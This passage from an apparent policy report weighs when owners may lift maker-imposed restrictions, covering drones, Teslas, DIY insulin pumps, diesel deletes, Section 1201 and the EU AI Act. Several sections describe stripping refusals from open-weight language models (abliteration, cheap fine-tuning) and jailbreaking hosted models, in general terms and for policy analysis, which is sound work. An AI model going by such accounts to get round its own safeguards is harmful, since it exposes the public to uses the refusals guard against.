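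## Deciding when owners may lift a restriction

Some measures that protect a restriction also interfere with repairs. As restrictions get harder to remove, makers need a better answer for owners who have a good reason to remove them.

### The case for owner control

The argument starts from property, since the maker may still control what a product does after someone buys it. In *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, Humphries gives the example of BMW, which offered subscriptions to turn on seat heaters already installed in its cars. BMW dropped the idea after customers objected to paying for hardware they had already bought.

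Makers can also impose restrictions after the sale. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, says that Sony removed the ability to run the Linux operating system on its PlayStation 3 and that Google disabled privacy settings on Android. Nintendo made its Wii U console unusable until the owner agreed to new terms.

Privacy can also be a reason to remove a restriction. DJI's unencrypted DroneID signal revealed a drone pilot's location to anyone with a radio receiver, which a law-abiding pilot may not want. But the authorities need a signal of this kind to find a pilot who is endangering an aircraft.

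Security researchers have to get past a product's protections to find out whether they work. Without such testing, DJI might never have found the flaws that the Bochum team reported.

Some limits are also badly drawn, like an altitude limit that is stricter than local law or a refusal that obstructs an emergency planner.

The property argument is weaker for AI models than for devices, because customers of a hosted model pay only for its answers, and even a downloaded model usually comes with a licence. Users can object that a refusal is mistaken, but it is harder for them to argue that the developer is interfering with their property.

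### When the maker stops supporting a product

Owners have an especially good case for lifting a restriction when the maker has abandoned the product. Humphries describes how Spotify disabled every unit of its $90 Car Thing, a music controller for cars, and how Nest shut down the online service that its $299 Revolv smart-home hubs needed to work. The startup Humane did much the same to its wearable AI pin, which cost up to $699. Only people who had bought a pin in the previous 90 days could get a full refund, according to Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025).

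Humphries proposes the principle that "support may end, but control should transfer". The maker could leave the device able to work without the maker's servers, publish what others need to write replacement software, or let the owner choose a new controller for the device. A maker that won't do any of these should tell buyers before the sale how long it guarantees support and which functions may disappear afterwards. The principle doesn't require companies to run free services for ever, and it exempts functions that really depend on a remote service.

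Humphries used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to work out the undocumented control protocol of Apple's discontinued AirPort routers and build a new management app, which worked on six models. The result weakens one reply makers can give, that outsiders would struggle to write the replacement software. Humphries estimates that someone repeating the work with the same method would need four to five days, and that manual analysis would take months. Nobody did the manual analysis for comparison, and the project also used billions of tokens.

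The new app leaves Apple's firmware in place. AI can make it easier to learn how a device works, but it can't supply the maker's secret signing key, so owners of a device that accepts only signed commands would still need the maker's cooperation.

Continued use has risks for other people too. Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control* warns that attackers can hijack devices that no longer get security updates. Transferring control at least allows someone else to fix the flaws. The transfer needn't remove every safety limit. For example, a drone could work without DJI's servers and still have a maximum altitude.

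### Do-it-yourself insulin delivery

The best evidence that owners can benefit from going beyond a maker's limits comes from people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. Many wear a sensor that tracks their blood glucose and a pump that delivers insulin. Without software to connect the two, they have to read the sensor and adjust the pump themselves.

Before any company sold an automated system, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote software that uses a glucose sensor's readings to adjust insulin automatically. They made the code public in 2015, according to The Hospitalist. Each user has to build their own system and use it at their own risk, as *Evidence on User-Led Innovation in Diabetes Technology (The OPEN Project)* explains.

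The software needed a pump that would accept outside commands. Some old Medtronic pumps did because of a security flaw, and Sophos News (2019) reported that patients were looking for them on eBay, Craigslist and Facebook years after Medtronic had stopped selling them. That June, the FDA, the American medical regulator, warned in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) that a stranger nearby could connect to certain older pumps and deliver too much insulin or stop delivery. The FDA knew of no patient harmed this way. Medtronic couldn't fix the pumps with an update, so it offered replacements, but a patient who accepted a more secure pump might lose the access that their own software relied on.

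In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested the software in a randomised trial called CREATE. They assigned 44 patients to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. About half of the 97 were children. The main measure was the share of time each patient's glucose stayed within the target range during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

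The share of time spent in the target blood sugar range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about three hours and 21 minutes more each day for the open-source group. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

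This is strong evidence that the software works, even though its co-inventor was one of the researchers. But the team used a pump that wasn't yet on sale, not an old one with a security flaw, so the trial didn't test removing a restriction. It was also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if one patient in 15 had a severe episode within 24 weeks, a group of 44 would have none about 5% of the time.

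*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared the open-source system with a commercial automated one, which CREATE didn't do. The study used the medical records of 198 young people in Canada and found no significant difference in time within the target range, with one case of severe low blood sugar in each group. The patients weren't randomly assigned, and after 18 months the researchers had time-in-range data for only 30 of the 143 open-source users. A diabetes clinic had also built and supported the open-source systems, so the results may not apply to patients who build one alone.

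In May 2019, the FDA warned that unreviewed combinations of devices could give inaccurate readings or unsafe doses, and that patients might not fully understand the risks. It cited one patient who needed medical attention for an insulin overdose after using an illegally marketed sensor with an unauthorised automated system. One report can't establish how often such overdoses happen, or whether the sensor or the software was at fault.

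JDRF, an American diabetes charity, responded that people with type 1 diabetes already take considerable risks every day and that most don't reach their glucose goals. A regulator who counts only the accidents a modification causes will miss the harm it prevents.

Medical opinion has since become more favourable to the patients. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* reports that professional groups once advised doctors against recommending these systems. The American and European diabetes associations now recommend supporting patients who choose them, according to Hejla and colleagues. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* notes that the FDA has also cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of one of the do-it-yourself programs.

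### The case against owner control

People who automate their own insulin pumps bear most of the risk themselves, although parents accept it on behalf of their children. An owner who unlocks a drone or a car also puts other people at risk. Aircraft passengers haven't agreed to fly near a drone whose owner has removed its altitude limit, and a pedestrian can't tell whether an approaching Tesla is running software local authorities haven't approved.

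Careful owners can also misjudge the danger. Suppose a modified car has a serious failure on one trip in 10,000. A driver who makes 100 trips has a 99% chance of seeing no failure and may conclude the modification is safe. The maker or regulator can combine records from thousands of cars and has a better chance of noticing the problem.

One person's good reason for modifying a system is little evidence of how others will use copies of it. Lewis's code was public, but the people who copied it were mostly other patients. With a modified language model, a novelist tired of refusals and a criminal who wants help with fraud can download the same file. Abliteration adds to the problem because it weakens refusals in general, including many that the novelist never objected to.

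Supporters of owner control can argue that the authorities should punish harmful uses, not modification itself. That is reasonable when the harm is limited and investigators can trace it to the person responsible. It is much less convincing for a biological weapon, because punishment comes too late for the victims, or for a drone that no longer broadcasts its identity, because its operator is harder to trace.

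Much of the disagreement is about who could be hurt and whether the change can spread beyond one owner. The maker has little ground for overruling an informed adult if only the owner is at risk and nobody else can use the change to cause harm. If strangers are at risk and anyone can copy the change, the owner's wishes should count for much less. Removing a Tesla's software restrictions is an intermediate case, since it can endanger strangers but doesn't spread as easily as a file.

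### Authorised unlocking

Authorised unlocking is meant to let people with a good reason lift a restriction while keeping it in place for everyone else. DJI, for example, issued unlocking licences for its drones' no-fly zones before it replaced enforced blocks with warnings.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic built similar programmes for cybersecurity, where a model's refusals can obstruct people defending computer systems. OpenAI began in February with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added higher tiers, while Anthropic was limiting its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that starting with a small group gave defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before similar models became widely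 available.

OpenAI's programme, now part of a product suite called Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Red also covers advanced security assessments. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids.

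| | DJI zone approvals | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Pilots whose application DJI approved | Blue: adults and organisations. Red: organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Defense: individuals and organisations. Higher tiers: organisations only |
| Checks | Manual review | Identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity | Photo ID, plus registration details for organisations. Higher tiers also need proof of relevant work and stricter security |
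| Records | Presumably the application and the licence | Approval doesn't exempt users from data retention | Anthropic requires data retention, with exemptions for some organisations' internal use |
| Withdrawal | Hard to enforce on an offline drone unless the licence expires | Individuals had to meet new account-security rules by 1 October 2026 to keep access | Anthropic may narrow or end access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies |

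OpenAI's help page on Daybreak doesn't describe how the company withdraws access from someone who misuses it. OpenAI hosts the models, so it can presumably withdraw access immediately.

Both companies try to keep access with the people they approved, because one approved firm could otherwise unlock the models for everyone else. OpenAI's approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular users or projects, and approved users can't resell it or build it into products for customers. Anthropic limits an organisation to 75 users in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access. It can separately approve a security firm to work for clients, but the clients may not send requests to the model or see its raw answers.

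An identity check also doesn't help if someone steals the account. OpenAI requires individuals to use stronger login methods, including a physical security key. Anthropic's Defense Access requires organisations to replace, at least every seven days, the keys their software uses to reach the model, so a stolen key soon stops working.

These programmes address only some of the arguments for owner control. Independent researchers can get Defense Access but can't apply for the tier that covers developing attacks, however skilled they are. Data retention may deter researchers who are studying an unfixed flaw. The company also decides who qualifies, which is awkward if a researcher wants to investigate its products. An outside appeal against refusals would make decisions fairer but slower. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and lets rejected applicants reapply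 after seven.

The same approach works poorly for open-weight models. A provider can reduce refusals for one customer without handing over the model, but a developer who sent less restricted weights to approved users would have to trust all of them not to share the files.

### Whether authorised routes reduce unauthorised removal

OpenAI and Anthropic don't give figures in their descriptions of these programmes for how many approved users would otherwise have turned to jailbreaks or modified models. The break-even rule for owners does suggest where an authorised route is most likely to help. Let *a* be the full cost of applying, including fees, delay and trouble. As before, *c* is the cost of unauthorised removal, *p* the chance of being caught, *F* the fine and *v* the value of the function. For someone who would get approval, applying is the better choice if

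*a* < *c* + *p*(*F* + *v*)

With the earlier figures for a Tesla owner ($600 for the device, a $15,000 fine and a function worth $6,000) and a 5% chance of being caught, the right-hand side is $1,650. Many owners would apply if applying cost them less than that. For a downloaded model, *c* and *p* are both close to zero, so almost any application is more trouble than using a modified copy. OpenAI and Anthropic can still attract applicants because their hosted models may be better at the work than any model people can download.

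Diabetes treatment provides some indirect evidence that an authorised route won't end unauthorised use if it costs more or does less. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports about 1,500 users of the three main do-it-yourself systems in 2019, and Hejla and colleagues cite at least 3,262 people who had reported using one by March 2024. Companies were selling approved systems by then, but the home-built ones still appealed to people who wanted lower costs or more control over the settings. The two counts may not be comparable, and growth might have been faster without the approved products.

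To test whether access replaces jailbreaking, a provider could count how often applicants tried to get past its safeguards before they applied. It could then compare later attempts by approved applicants with those by similar people still waiting for a decision. A fall only among approved applicants would be good evidence of the effect. The provider would also have to check that it wasn't counting fewer attempts merely because approved users now meet fewer refusals.

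### When to keep, relax or drop a restriction

A maker should keep a restriction for everyone outside closely supervised research if removing it could cause severe, irreversible harm to people who never accepted the risk, and if one person could share the change with many others. The restriction on detailed help with biological weapons meets both conditions.

Relaxing a restriction for approved users makes sense when an ability is dangerous in general use but an identifiable group needs it. The maker must also be able to detect misuse and end access, as a provider of hosted cybersecurity models can. It should publish its conditions and explain refusals, because people with legitimate work will otherwise have more reason to seek an unauthorised route.

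If the risk falls mainly on the owner, the maker should offer a supported way to lift the restriction, with a clear warning. For example, an insulin pump maker could let patients connect their own software using a key that only they hold. Patients would then no longer need a pump that a stranger can also control.

A restriction should be removed when the reason for it no longer applies, for instance because a regulator has approved the function or the maker has ended support. It should also be removed if a warning would prevent about as much harm. The end of support doesn't justify removing limits that protect other people, since a drone can hit an aircraft whether or not its maker still supports it.

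South Korea's lock on Chinese-built Teslas is harder to judge. Full Self-Driving can endanger other road users, which is a reason to keep the lock for now, but the ministry should set a date for comparing how the Chinese-built and American-built cars perform on the road. If they perform equally well and the remaining risk is acceptable, the ministry should let owners use the function. If the Chinese-built cars perform worse, that would be a better reason for the lock than where they were built.

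## Penalties for removal and legal permission to modify

Some people remove restrictions whatever the maker decides. The law can punish them, whoever sold them the means, or whoever does harm afterwards. Courts in China have imprisoned people who unlocked drones for others, and American prosecutors spent years pursuing companies that sold kits for disabling the pollution controls on diesel trucks. South Korean police instead targeted drivers who had unlocked Full Self-Driving.

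### What each kind of case has to prove

To punish someone for removing a restriction, prosecutors have to prove that a law protected it and that this person got past it, but not that anyone was hurt. Finding the person is harder, because most removals happen in private and few products send data to their maker the way Teslas do.

A case against a seller depends on what the product is for. The seller may reply that the product has lawful uses, so prosecutors look at how it works and how the seller advertised it. Sellers are easier to find because customers have to be able to find them. Police can make a test purchase, and payment records may lead to other buyers. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of leading the police to the seller, a seller with 21 customers has a 19% chance of being caught, and one with 500 has a 99% chance.

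When someone has already done harm, prosecutors may not need to mention that a restriction was removed. On 30 November 2024, detection systems at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California picked up a drone that flew for nearly an hour and climbed about a mile, according to DroneXL (2025). American rules normally limit small drones to 400 feet. Officers arrested the pilot at San Francisco airport as he tried to board a flight to China, and he pleaded guilty to violating national defence airspace. The offence was flying in that airspace, so it didn't matter how the drone had got so high. This approach doesn't punish people whose modifications cause no harm, but it works only if investigators can trace the harm to a person.

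### Section 1201

The main American law on removing software restrictions is Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The section makes it illegal to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so the law covers phones and tractors as well as films. A plaintiff must show that the measure controls access to such a work and that the defendant circumvented it. Appeals courts disagree about whether the plaintiff must also show a connection to copyright infringement.

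Separate provisions ban supplying a tool or service if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. Criminal penalties, up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so businesses face a much greater risk of them than hobbyists do.

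Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses during the next three years. The exemptions don't lift the ban on supplying tools, so an owner may be allowed to unlock a device even though nobody is clearly allowed to sell a tool for doing it. This makes an exemption much more useful to the few people who can write their own tools than to everyone who would need to buy one.

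### What the current exemptions allow

The Federal Register (2024) lists the exemptions now in force, which took effect on 28 October 2024.

| Product or purpose | What the exemption allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and similar portable devices | Switching to another network, running lawfully obtained apps and removing software | The network's operator must authorise the connection |
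| Land vehicles and boats | Diagnosis, repair and lawful modification, plus access to the vehicle's operating data | The repair and data exemptions leave out programs reached through a separate subscription |
| Consumer devices in general | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair | The work must follow the original specifications or authorised changes to them |
| Medical devices | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair, plus patients' access to their own data | The data exemption gives no protection under other laws |
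| Security research | Good-faith testing for flaws | The researcher needs a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission, and must work in a setting designed to avoid harm |

Most of the removals in the earlier cases would be hard to fit within these exemptions. A consumer drone isn't a land vehicle or a boat, so its owner would probably have to rely on the general exemption for consumer devices, which covers repairs such as replacing a broken motor but not removing an altitude limit. A Tesla owner may modify a car only in ways that are otherwise lawful, and the subscription limit probably excludes Full Self-Driving where Tesla sells it by subscription. Patients can read the data from their insulin pumps, but sending a pump new commands from home-made software is hard to describe as repair.

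An exemption also removes only one legal obstacle. The vehicle exemption states that it is no defence against environmental or transport regulations, and security researchers can still face claims under anti-hacking law.

The review isn't designed to settle whether a modification is safe. In 2024, opponents of the medical repair exemption argued that it undermined the FDA's standards for maintaining equipment. The Register replied that the review focuses on copyright and that users still have to obey other laws. That division is sensible, but it means neither the ban nor an exemption is good evidence of how dangerous it is to remove a restriction.

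### Why AI research did not get an exemption

In the same review, researchers asked for permission to get past safeguards on generative AI systems, including account checks. They wanted to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output, and said Section 1201 discouraged this work. Opponents replied that the proposal was broad enough to cover Blu-ray players, that the researchers hadn't explained which locks they needed to get past, and that it was too early to make rules for a new technology.

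The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It thought that Section 1201 would not apply to most of the proposed research but that certain prompts might violate it. It also accepted academics' accounts of a "chilling effect".

The Register considered only hosted systems and recommended refusing the exemption. In her view, the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption wouldn't solve them. A provider could still close a researcher's account, for example. She acknowledged the research was important and suggested Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security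 Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Losing on these grounds partly helped researchers, because conduct outside Section 1201 needs no exemption. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, reports that the Office had clarified this after repeated requests from the Hacking Policy Council. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that researchers still have no clear legal protection. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal, and other techniques may violate anti-hacking law.

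The refusal doesn't settle whether Section 1201 applies to open-weight models. The law seems a poor fit for abliteration, because someone who has downloaded a model already has full access to its weights, and refusal training only affects what the model writes. If courts agree, removing refusals doesn't violate Section 1201, and a program such as Heretic isn't a circumvention tool. Encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware would be much closer to the locks Congress had in mind.

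### The 2027 review and repair laws

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intends to recommend keeping all but one of the existing exemptions. The exception is medical device repair, where opponents raised enough objections that supporters must make their case again with new evidence. Supporters of new, expanded or contested exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later.

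Repair laws can go further than an exemption by limiting the locks a maker may use. The European Union's 2024 repair directive, which applies from 31 July 2026, bars manufacturers of listed products from using software or hardware techniques that impede repair unless they have a legitimate and objective reason. The original list includes phones, tablets and washing machines, but not cars or drones. Oregon and Colorado restrict parts pairing, in which software rejects or limits a replacement part the maker hasn't approved. Both states exempt several product types, including motor vehicles.

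These laws could affect the protection of messages between components, because that protection can also block spare parts. They don't give owners a right to functions the maker has blocked, so a maker can generally comply by letting repairers install and pair a working part while leaving an altitude limit or region lock in place.

### Prison for unlocking drones in China

Police in Fujian province arrested a man in April 2022 for unlocking drones for 21 owners. A court sentenced him to six months in prison and confiscated the 6,850 yuan he had earned (about $940, or $45 per customer), according to South China Morning Post's *Thrill-seeking drone owners and their hackers under threat of jail*, which cites the judiciary's official newspaper. The newspaper described the offence as "threatening national security and disturbing public order", which sounds more like the court's reasoning than the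 name of a charge.

The charge is clearer in a Shanghai case, where a court convicted two people of providing programs for invading computer systems and sentenced one to seven months and the other to five. The offence is supplying the program, so prosecutors don't need to prove that a customer flew somewhere dangerous. State television said the case set a precedent. The account doesn't give the number of customers.

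James Zimmerman, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the sentencing extreme and argued that people who film their friends at the Great Wall have no criminal intent. His objection is strongest for drone owners. There is a stronger case for penalizing someone who unlocks drones for 21 strangers with little idea what they will do with them, though six months is still harsh for $940 of business.

In December 2025 the Ministry of Public Security expanded the effort by starting a campaign against illegal drone use called "Clean Skies". The same month, Zhitong Finance (2025) reported that Shanghai police had uncovered five cases in which unlocking services used online battery-repair shops as cover. Unlocking could also disable a battery's short-circuit protection, creating a fire risk.

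On 18 May 2026 the ministry published ten further cases of tampering with drones' flight controls. Xinhua's *China vows crackdown on illegal drone flight system tampering* (2026) reports that some suspects had helped customers get past altitude limits and no-fly zones, while others had changed the factory settings for how much a drone can carry. Police had arrested 16 people between January and March, according to Unmanned Airspace's *China arrests multiple suspects for alleged illegal drone use*. The investigations were still under way, so these cases had not yet led to convictions.

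Rules for ordinary owners have also become stricter. China's national regulation on drone flights, the State Council's *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例* (2023), took effect in January 2024. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's table of penalties for breaking it, *违反《无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例》处罚裁量基准表*, sets the fine for flying an unregistered drone at no more than 200 yuan (under $30) in a minor case and 20,000 yuan in a serious one.

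Further rules, announced in May 2026, took effect in July. Owners have to register their drones with local authorities, hand over flight data and get permission before flying in restricted zones, according to CNews' *Китай массово отказывается от БПЛА из-за новых строгих норм эксплуатации* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The rules also burden owners who have not modified their drones. A dealer told the newspaper that second-hand prices had fallen by about 30% as owners sold their drones, and a manufacturer said it had more than halved its prices and was losing money on every drone.

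### Diesel trucks

Pollution controls on American diesel trucks are the best-measured example of owners removing a restriction on a large scale. According to DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026), some owners install a "tuner", which reprograms the truck's software, or a kit that lets them remove the soot filter. The Clean Air Act bans tampering with the controls and selling parts meant to defeat them.

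In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about ten years, or roughly 15% of those originally built with them. It expected the trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of soot over their lifetimes. The agency based the estimate on evidence from its investigations of companies, so it may have missed trucks modified with other companies' products.

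Sellers were a practical target because one company can equip thousands of trucks. By January 2026, more than a dozen criminal cases were pending and over 20 investigations were open, according to Car Dealership Guy's *DOJ pulls back on criminal cases tied to emissions defeat devices* (2026). That is roughly one case or investigation for every 17,000 trucks in the EPA's estimate. The same number of cases against individual owners would have deterred few of them. Penalties for suppliers could be heavy. Carscoops' *US Stops Going After People Who Emissions-Delete Diesel Trucks* mentions a $10 million fine for a North Carolina shop, and the mechanic Troy Lake served seven months in prison for conspiring to disable emissions controls.

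President Trump then pardoned Lake, and in January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems. E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* describes this as a reversal from the first Trump administration, which had made such cases a priority. The department said publicly that it wanted to use resources efficiently and avoid "overcriminalization", according to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting*. In an internal memo, the department also argued that tampering with emissions software is only a civil violation, contrary to the long-held view of career prosecutors and EPA lawyers.

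The change also helped companies that had already been convicted. On 12 March 2026 a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, a seller of truck parts, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. The company's law firm, Sidley (2026), says the government didn't oppose the request.

Civil penalties remain, and National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) warns that breaking the law can still be expensive. But a company that expects to earn more than it pays in fines can treat them as a business cost, while its owner can't treat a prison sentence that way. The DOJ curbed prosecutions without any change to the statute, so a maker who relies on legal deterrence also has to consider whether prosecutors will keep enforcing the law. A new EPA estimate using the 2020 method would help show whether tampering increases.

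Modified AI models differ from these trucks in ways that mostly make enforcement harder. Closing a supplier of truck parts cuts off later customers, but people can keep sharing copies of a public model without its maker's involvement. Inspectors can measure a truck's exhaust, but nobody has a comparable way to add up the harm from models that no longer refuse requests. The Clean Air Act also specifies the conduct it bans, while no comparable American statute makes removing a model's refusals a general offence.

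### Whom to pursue

For devices, cases against commercial sellers deter the most for a given effort. The Fujian case dealt with the source of 21 removals, and a seller risks losing both their business and their freedom. Pursuing owners makes sense mainly where the maker can find them with little effort, as Tesla can, and remote blocking may make many of those prosecutions unnecessary. Cases against people who do serious harm are worth bringing even if they deter no one, but they come too late to prevent the first harm.

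Sellers abroad are harder to prosecute. The Russian company that was selling drone modifications in 2017 faced little risk of prosecution in Europe, and the group behind the 1001 firmware works for its own country's army.

People who modify models are harder still to deter. Many publish under an account name and charge nothing, so there is no payment to trace or sale to prosecute. A developer can sue over a broken licence, but must first identify the person and find a court with jurisdiction over them. If investigators could identify half of all modifiers, half of those lived within a court's jurisdiction, and half of the resulting cases succeeded, only one modifier in eight would face a penalty. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published uncensored models. At that rate, more than 900 would escape any penalty, and any one of them could supply uncensored models to everyone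 else.

Heavier penalties would do little about this because the chance of facing one is so low. Businesses that charge for access to modified models are more promising targets, since they have customers, bank accounts and usually a public website. But many of the services that Lin and colleagues studied offered adult role-play. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that a particular service was selling help with fraud, malware or another crime, which takes more evidence than showing that its model no longer refuses requests.

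## Duties of makers, modifiers and hosts

Few people who modify AI models are prosecuted, so lawmakers have also placed duties on businesses that are easier to find. In the European Union, several laws cover a product's maker and anyone who modifies the product and sells it. Websites that host modified models still mostly follow their own rules.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. A company that only uses a system in its work is a deployer and has far fewer duties. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes how a deployer can become a provider, sometimes without noticing. This change of role matters mainly for AI models, because the Act leaves cars and drones largely to their own safety laws.

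The clearest cases involve high-risk systems, which the Act defines partly by sensitive uses such as recruitment. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own brand on it, changes it substantially or starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg think a personnel department that runs a few job applicants through ChatGPT immediately becomes a provider, even if staff check the results by hand. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

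The Act is much less clear about the duties of someone who changes the weights of a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks. Its article on passing responsibility along the supply chain covers only high-risk systems. Recital 109, part of the Act's introductory text, says that duties after a modification should be limited to that modification, but doesn't specify who has them.

Hacker and Holweg argue that these duties must sometimes fall on the modifier. Otherwise, a company could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result, since the original developer may not know about the change. This is a good argument about what the law should achieve, but it relies on an analogy, and they accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

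The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a simpler test, under which a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. This lets a company work out before it starts whether it would become the provider. However, the guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and don't bind the courts.

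### Why removing refusals falls below the threshold

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

The Financial Times removed this model's refusals in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the American law firm Akerman. If the journalist had instead used a fast data-centre processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would have performed 6 × 10¹⁷ operations in ten minutes.

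The table compares this with a $200 fine-tuning job, roughly what another team spent to remove the restrictions from a model of the same size. The table assumes that the processor costs $2 an hour to rent and always runs at full speed.

| Change to the model | Processor time | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated removal of refusals | 10 minutes | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 3.5 million |
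| Fine-tuning for $200 | 100 hours | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | About 1 in 5,800 |
| Smallest change that reaches the threshold | About 580,000 hours | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | All of it |

One processor would need about 67 years to reach the threshold, and renting it for that long would cost about $1.2 million. Even if the ten-minute removal took a thousand times as much computing as estimated here, it would use less than 1/3,000 of the threshold. Abliteration also may not count as training, because it edits the weights directly.

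The threshold separates companies that nearly build a new model from the many that adapt one for ordinary business. But because it measures the effort a modification takes, it can miss the removal of refusals, which takes very little effort.

### The Oxford test

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a second way for a modifier to become a provider. A modifier below the threshold would have to carry out a consequence scan, a structured assessment of who the changed model could affect and how it could fail. They take the method from engineering, where companies rank possible failures by how severe, likely and detectable they are. If the scan found a major new or increased risk, the modifier would become a provider, even if the change used very little compute.

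| Change | Compute threshold alone | Oxford test |
|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions for the model | Doesn't apply | Not a provider, unless the instructions create a major risk |
| Connecting the model to ordinary company documents | Doesn't apply | Not a provider |
| Connecting it to a nuclear regulator's documents | Doesn't apply | Possibly a provider |
| Brief fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data | Not a provider | Not a provider |
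| Brief fine-tuning on hateful or biased data | Not a provider | Provider |
| Changing the weights to disable refusals | Not a provider | Provider |

The Oxford test fits the evidence on refusals much better. It also catches accidental damage, such as safeguards weakened by fine-tuning on harmless data, if the modifier looks for it.

The test is weak because it relies on modifiers to assess their own changes. Hacker and Holweg give no number for a "major" risk, so two honest companies could assess the same change differently. Someone who publishes models with their restrictions removed under a false name probably won't assess the risk at all. The Act also applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and it exempts many open-source models from some of the documentation duties. The test would therefore have the most effect on businesses that sell access to modified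 models.

For those businesses, full provider duties may be excessive. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the EU create a middle category for companies that make a substantial change. These companies would have to test for the risks they may have added but wouldn't take on every duty of the original developer. Small companies could use templates for the paperwork.

### What developers of the most capable models must do

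The Act's strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. On the estimate above, Llama 3.3 is just below that threshold.

Under Article 55, providers of these models have to test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, covers tampering more directly. Companies that follow it should use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaking, taking into account how they release the model.

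That standard is hard to meet for open weights, since refusal training has failed nearly every serious test of this kind. A developer could more credibly argue that the model isn't dangerous even without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or that it lacks the relevant knowledge because the developer filtered the training data.

The group's definition also poses a problem because it refers to the capabilities of "the most advanced" models. A model might drop out of the group when better ones appear, even though people can still download and modify it. Hacker and Holweg therefore prefer a fairly fixed standard.

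From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments also ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans don't depend on how much computing a modification took, so they can apply to a small image model that someone modified with very little. It is less clear whether they apply to a website that only stores the model.

### Liability for harm after a change

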